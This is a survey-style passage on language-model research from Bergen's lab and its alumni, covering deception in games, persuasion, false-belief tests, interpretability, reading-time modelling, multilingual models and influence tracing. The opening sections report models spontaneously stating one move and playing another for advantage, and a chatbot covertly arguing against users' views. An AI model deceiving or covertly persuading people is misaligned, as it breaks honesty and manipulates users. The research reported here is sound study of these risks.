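In the Turing tests, the researchers told the models to deceive. In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) investigated whether models would deceive without being told to when it was to their advantage. The paper appeared in the journal *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in 2026.

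They used games in which two players each choose between two actions, and each player's payoff depends on both choices. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. With typical payoffs, both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, but two defectors do worse than two cooperators. A player can therefore gain by promising to cooperate and then defecting, if the other player believes the promise and cooperates.

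Taylor and Bergen added a stage in which the model could write anything to the other player. They then compared the action stated in its message with the action it took. The setup did not require the model to lie, and the conditions differed in how useful a lie would be.

Taylor and Bergen preregistered the study and tested 18 models. Every model misrepresented its action in at least some conditions, and the models generally did so more often when doing so would benefit them. Models that were better at reasoning also tended to deceive more. Taylor and Bergen see this as a sign of a trade-off between reasoning ability and honesty.

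Mistakes alone would not explain why mismatches between word and action were more common when they benefited the model, though a model might sometimes announce one move and then lose track of its plan. A better objection is that bluffing is an accepted part of many games, so a model that bluffs in one may not lie to a customer or an employer. The link with reasoning is also only a correlation. Companies train their models differently, and something other than reasoning ability could make some models less honest. To test whether reasoning ability is the cause, researchers would need to improve one model's reasoning while keeping the rest of its training the same.

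### Persuasion and its risks

Jones and Bergen surveyed the wider evidence in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Language Statistics*, released as a preprint in 2024 and published in *Artificial Intelligence Review* in 2026. They distinguished what models can do from what they tend to do. The distinction matters because different people would have to act on each. A model that can persuade is dangerous mainly if someone chooses to misuse it, while a model that tends to deceive can cause harm even when its user means well.

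Jones and Bergen concluded that models could write text as persuasive as what people write, and that they seemed able to produce deceptive statements selectively. The effects on people's opinions were still fairly small. Jones and Bergen expected that these effects could grow with developments such as further training aimed at persuasion, the use of images and voices, and social relationships between people and chatbots. They left open how persuasive AI could become, whether true claims have a natural advantage over false ones, and how well the proposed safeguards would work in practice.

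The part about small effects is now out of date, at least for direct conversation. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

However, the effect depends heavily on how the AI tries to persuade people. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had a chatbot quietly argue against users' opinions on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by about 1 percentage point. One conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved them by 21 points. This is reassuring about hidden influence, but it also means that knowing a chatbot is trying to persuade them doesn't protect people much.

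### Shared conventions

People who talk repeatedly also influence each other by settling on shared terms. Two people who keep identifying the same odd drawing for each other might start with "the one that looks like a man leaning back with one leg out" and end with "the leaner". The short name works because both remember how they arrived at it. Psychologists call this shared habit a convention.

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, tested whether models form conventions as people do in a communication game that involved more than text. Jones had by then moved to Stony Brook University, and Bergen was again a co-author. The researchers checked whether partners understood each other more often, used more consistent wording and needed fewer words as a game went on. Pairs of people and pairs of models both showed this pattern, but mixed pairs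 of a person and a model did not form conventions in the same way.

The models succeed with each other, so they can probably form conventions. The difficulty seems to come from the pairing, perhaps because a description that is clear to one partner is less clear to the other.

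## Where the researchers went and what they study now, 2024–2026

Jones was one of five researchers whose departures Bergen's lab announced in autumn 2025 in UC San Diego's *Transitions aplenty*. He had finished his doctorate in 2024 and stayed on as a postdoc to work on persuasion and deception. He now directs the CLIC Lab at Stony Brook University. According to *Cameron Jones*, the university's profile of him for journalists, the lab studies how language models work and how they affect people psychologically. Lab members are studying why people come to trust or distrust AI, and whether the reasons an AI system gives for its answers are the real ones. A master's student in the lab investigated "AI psychosis", a loose term for delusions that seem to develop or worsen during long conversations with chatbots.

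Trott finished his doctorate in 2022 and taught at UC San Diego before opening the Language, Cognition, and Computation (LCC) Lab at Rutgers University–Newark in January 2026. Pamela Rivière, a neuroscientist and former postdoc in Bergen's lab, is now a postdoc at Rutgers–Newark. One LCC Lab project returns to the old question about the body by comparing models trained on images, on text and on both to find out which best accounts for people's concepts.

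Michaelov left in 2024 for Roger Levy's psycholinguistics lab at MIT and has since moved to Oxford. Chang is a research scientist at Google DeepMind and works on multilinguality for Gemini, Google's main family of language models. Catherine Arnett, a linguistics student who worked with the lab, went to EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models.

UC San Diego lists four current doctoral students in the lab. Sam Taylor, who ran the deception study with Bergen, works on decision-making in people and language models. Aaron Cohen compares how people and models represent events. Zach Studdiford studies what can be learned about human cognition from models, and how to make the models' built-in assumptions more like people's. Yoonwon Jung studies how language and culture affect people's concepts of emotion. None of these descriptions includes movement or perception, which the lab was once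 known for.

### The false belief task on 41 models

The former students still work together. In early 2026 Trott returned to the false belief task with Taylor, Jones, Michaelov and Rivière in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. The 2023 study had tested a single version of GPT-3, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat it exactly. This time they gave the same 192 passages to 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models came from five families, including Meta's Llama 3 and EleutherAI's Pythia.

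In 14 of the 41 models, the probabilities of the two locations reliably depended on whether the character had seen the object move, always in the right direction. The best model, a version of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, favoured the right location in 74.5% of passages, the same score as GPT-3 in 2023. The models averaged 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing and 82.7% for people who had followed the story. None of the 41 models, when used as a distributional baseline, fully accounted for the effect in humans.

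Accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in a model's parameters, while neither the amount of training text nor extra training to follow instructions made a reliable difference. The trend was loose, though, and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo was more accurate than the 32-billion-parameter version. The researchers also ran seven larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. All seven gave answers that varied with what the character knew, but the best was right only 73.4% of the time, and again none explained the whole human effect.

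Most of these models are small by the standards of late 2026. The researchers left out the leading commercial systems because companies reveal too little about how they train them, so the result doesn't show the limits of the strongest systems. It is better evidence about learning from text, because the models had trained on far more language than anyone encounters in a lifetime and still performed worse than people.

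Trott and colleagues' new finding is that people share GPT-3's leaning towards the original location after the word "thinks". Readers were more likely to name the original location when the last sentence was about where Sean "thinks" the book is than when it was only about where he goes to find it. As with GPT-3, the reason may be that people often say "thinks" about beliefs they doubt.

The human bias was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range, so text could in principle be enough to teach it. That makes sense, because the bias goes with a particular word, and word statistics capture such associations well. Working out what Sean knows, by contrast, requires keeping track of who was in the room. But the human answers came from the 2023 experiment, which was not designed to test this idea, and the two kinds of final sentence differ in more than the verb. An experiment that changed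 only the verb would be more convincing.

### When a finding about one model applies to another

Testing 41 models is better than testing one, but it doesn't show how language models in general behave. Models from the same family behaved alike on the task, so the 41 are closer to five independent samples than to 41.

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) had discussed the same problem for research that looks inside models. If researchers find a group of components that does a certain job in one model, they have to decide what counts as "the same" before they can conclude that other models contain it too. Trott proposes five kinds of similarity.

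| Kind of similarity | Example of a claim about two models |
|---|---|
| Functional | Both have a component that does this job |
| Developmental | The component appears at the same point in training |
| Positional | It is in the same layer, or at the same relative depth |
| Relational | It works with other components in the same way |
| Configurational | Its parameters form a similar pattern |

Trott tested developmental and positional similarity on a very simple component, a type of attention head. An attention head controls how much each earlier token (a word or word-part) contributes when the model processes the current one. Some heads attend mostly to the token immediately before, which helps the model predict what comes next. Trott looked for these heads in four sizes of Pythia, which EleutherAI released with snapshots from throughout training. Each size came in nine versions, trained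 on the same text from different random starting points.

The heads appeared at nearly the same time in all 36 models, after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the amount of training explained 95% of the variation in how strongly a model's best head attended to the previous token. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more strongly. The heads' location was much less predictable. Even among versions of the smallest model, they were sometimes in the third layer and sometimes in the fourth.

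This was close to the easiest test possible, since the models shared a design and a training text. Trott accepts this, but argues that if findings did not carry over between these models, they would be unlikely to carry over between less similar ones. He also measured only where the heads attend, so the study does not show how much the models' predictions depend on them. Trott argues that even if automated tools could soon inspect every new model individually, researchers would still need a way to describe what the models have in common.

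### Phases of training, reading time and the N400

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) found a similar regularity in what models predict. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, they compared models with n-grams, the simplest statistics of word order. A bigram probability is how often one word follows another. If "peanut" occurs 1,000 times in a text and "butter" follows it 600 times, the bigram probability of "butter" after "peanut" is 0.6. A trigram uses the two preceding words, and a 5-gram uses the preceding four.

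The researchers examined more than 1,400 snapshots, taken during training, of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Most were transformers, the usual design for language models, but some were Mamba or RWKV models. All went through the same phases. First, their predictions came to follow word frequency. Then the influence of frequency fell and that of 5-grams rose, and finally both levelled off.

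At the peak of the first phase, a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to its context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that a model gave to words. The share dropped later, but it was at least half throughout training except at the very start.

Chang and Bergen had seen the early stages of this in their four models in 2021. The new study suggests that the phases come from predicting the next word, whatever the model's design, although the Mamba and RWKV models were small and trained only briefly. In the late phase, the largest models moved furthest from the simple statistics and began to outperform smaller models on standard tests.

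These phases help explain conflicting findings about human readers. Earlier studies found that the better a language model predicts text, the better its surprisal predicts how long people look at each word, but later studies found that very good models do worse. Michaelov and Bergen (2026), in *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time*, compared Pythia's surprisal with reading times from four datasets and N400s from nine studies. During the first 2 billion tokens of training, the fit to reading time improved while the fit to the N400 stayed poor. After that, more training and more parameters improved the fit to the N400 but worsened the fit to reading time.

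Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, offer an explanation. People usually look at a word for less than a quarter of a second, and they need more than 100 milliseconds of that to prepare the next eye movement. They therefore start moving on while the brain is still responding to the previous word, before they can fully work out what the sentence means so far. By then, they may have only a rough expectation based on the last word or two.

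The eye movements of 470 people fitted this idea. Reading time correlated better with a word's frequency and bigram surprisal than with surprisal from longer n-grams, and Pythia's surprisal generally matched reading time best at the point in training when its predictions were most like those of n-gram models. The pattern was much the same with two other sets of models and in a second dataset, from 14 people reading a novel.

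At their best, the language models still did slightly better than n-gram counts alone. Michaelov and Levy suggest that the models may estimate the same statistics more smoothly or also pick up similarities in meaning. They do not claim that n-grams explain everything about reading. The texts were ordinary prose, and sentences written to be difficult could give different results.

This complicates using language models as a distributional baseline, because the model that best predicts the N400 is not the one that best predicts reading time. If a large model's surprisal can't explain why people slow down at a word, a smaller model or a simple table of word pairs still might, in which case the statistics of language would account for the effect.

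### Languages other than English

Most of the lab's experiments are in English, but Chang and Arnett, with Bergen, studied languages with far less training text. Developers often make up for this shortage by training one model on many languages at once. For *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023), Chang, Arnett and colleagues trained more than 10,000 small models to find out when that helps. The study covered 252 languages and won an Outstanding Paper award.

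They expressed the benefit as an amount of text. If a model trained on a million tokens of one language plus text from ten others predicts that language as well as a model trained on 1.2 million tokens of it alone, the other languages are worth 20% more text. For languages with only a million tokens, the benefit averaged 33% in the best case, where the added languages were similar to the target. Similar grammar helped more than shared vocabulary.

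When a language already had a billion tokens of training text, adding a billion tokens of other languages made models worse at it. The effect was like removing 63% of the original text in the largest models and 88% in the smallest. Because the effect was greater in smaller models, the likely cause is that languages have to share a model's limited capacity. But even the largest models had only 45 million parameters, nearly 4,000 times fewer than GPT-3. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about a system like Gemini, which may have room for many languages.

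Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2024) then released *Goldfish*, a set of 1,154 small models, each trained on one of 350 languages. For 215 of those languages, no single-language model had been publicly available. In 98 of the 204 languages compared, the Goldfish models predicted text better than each of four multilingual models that had more than ten times as many parameters. One of the four, BLOOM, did worse in 20 of its 46 training languages than a bigram model, which predicts each token from only the one before it. Only 0.07 megabytes of BLOOM's 1.61 terabytes of training text was in Akan, a language with about 8 million native speakers.

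The Goldfish models also scored slightly higher than other small models on a test of grammar, but close to chance on reasoning. The English model trained on a gigabyte of text completes "Goldfish are" with "a species of fish that are found in the sea", which is grammatical but wrong, because goldfish live in fresh water.

A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, produces more tokens for the same content in some languages than in others. That makes a model slower and more expensive to use in those languages. Arnett, Chang and colleagues trained about 7,000 tokenizers for 97 languages, each on a single language, in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025). The gaps remained even with the same amount of text and the same vocabulary size, so they are not due only to shared tokenizers learning from more text in some languages than in others.

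Part of the cause is that most tokenizers never join text across a space, so a passage needs at least as many tokens as it has words. Languages differ greatly in how much a single word can express. One word of Eastern Canadian Inuktitut can mean "They wanted to catch a walrus". When Arnett and colleagues let tokens run across spaces, the gaps shrank and texts took fewer tokens overall. Choosing a vocabulary size for each language also narrowed the gaps, but enlarging every language's vocabulary to the same size did not. Texts with fewer tokens should certainly take less computation to process, but the researchers didn't train any language models with the new tokenizers, so nobody knows yet whether the models would be any better.

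### Tracing answers to training text

While still a student, Chang also worked at Google on tracing what a model has learned back to its training text. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) developed TrackStar, a method that searches the training text for the passages that most influenced a given answer.

For any piece of text, researchers can calculate a gradient, which shows how a small change to each parameter would affect the probability of that text. TrackStar calculates one gradient for the answer and one for every training passage. It compresses each to about 65,000 numbers and reduces the weight of numbers that tend to be large whatever the text. The influence score is the cosine similarity of the two resulting lists, g(passage) and g(answer):

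influence = g(passage) · g(answer) / (|g(passage)| × |g(answer)|)

The score is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and around 0 if they are unrelated. A high score means training on the passage should have made the answer more probable.

Chang and colleagues applied TrackStar to a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages of its training text. They tested it on 5,415 facts, such as which country Carleton College is in. An ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, with at least one in its top ten results for 84.5% of the facts, against 51.5% for TrackStar. But when the researchers gave the finished model one more training step on a retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for passages from the keyword search.

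The passages that most affect an answer therefore often don't contain it. The model's answer that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa was correct, but the passage that most influenced it was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The answer may have been based only on the name, so its being right is weak evidence that the model had learned the fact. For larger models and models trained for longer, the influential passages stated the fact more often.

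One extra training step is an imperfect measure of influence, because a model that learned a common fact early may change little when trained on it again. A more direct test would be to remove the passages and retrain the model from scratch, but that is too expensive for a model of this size.
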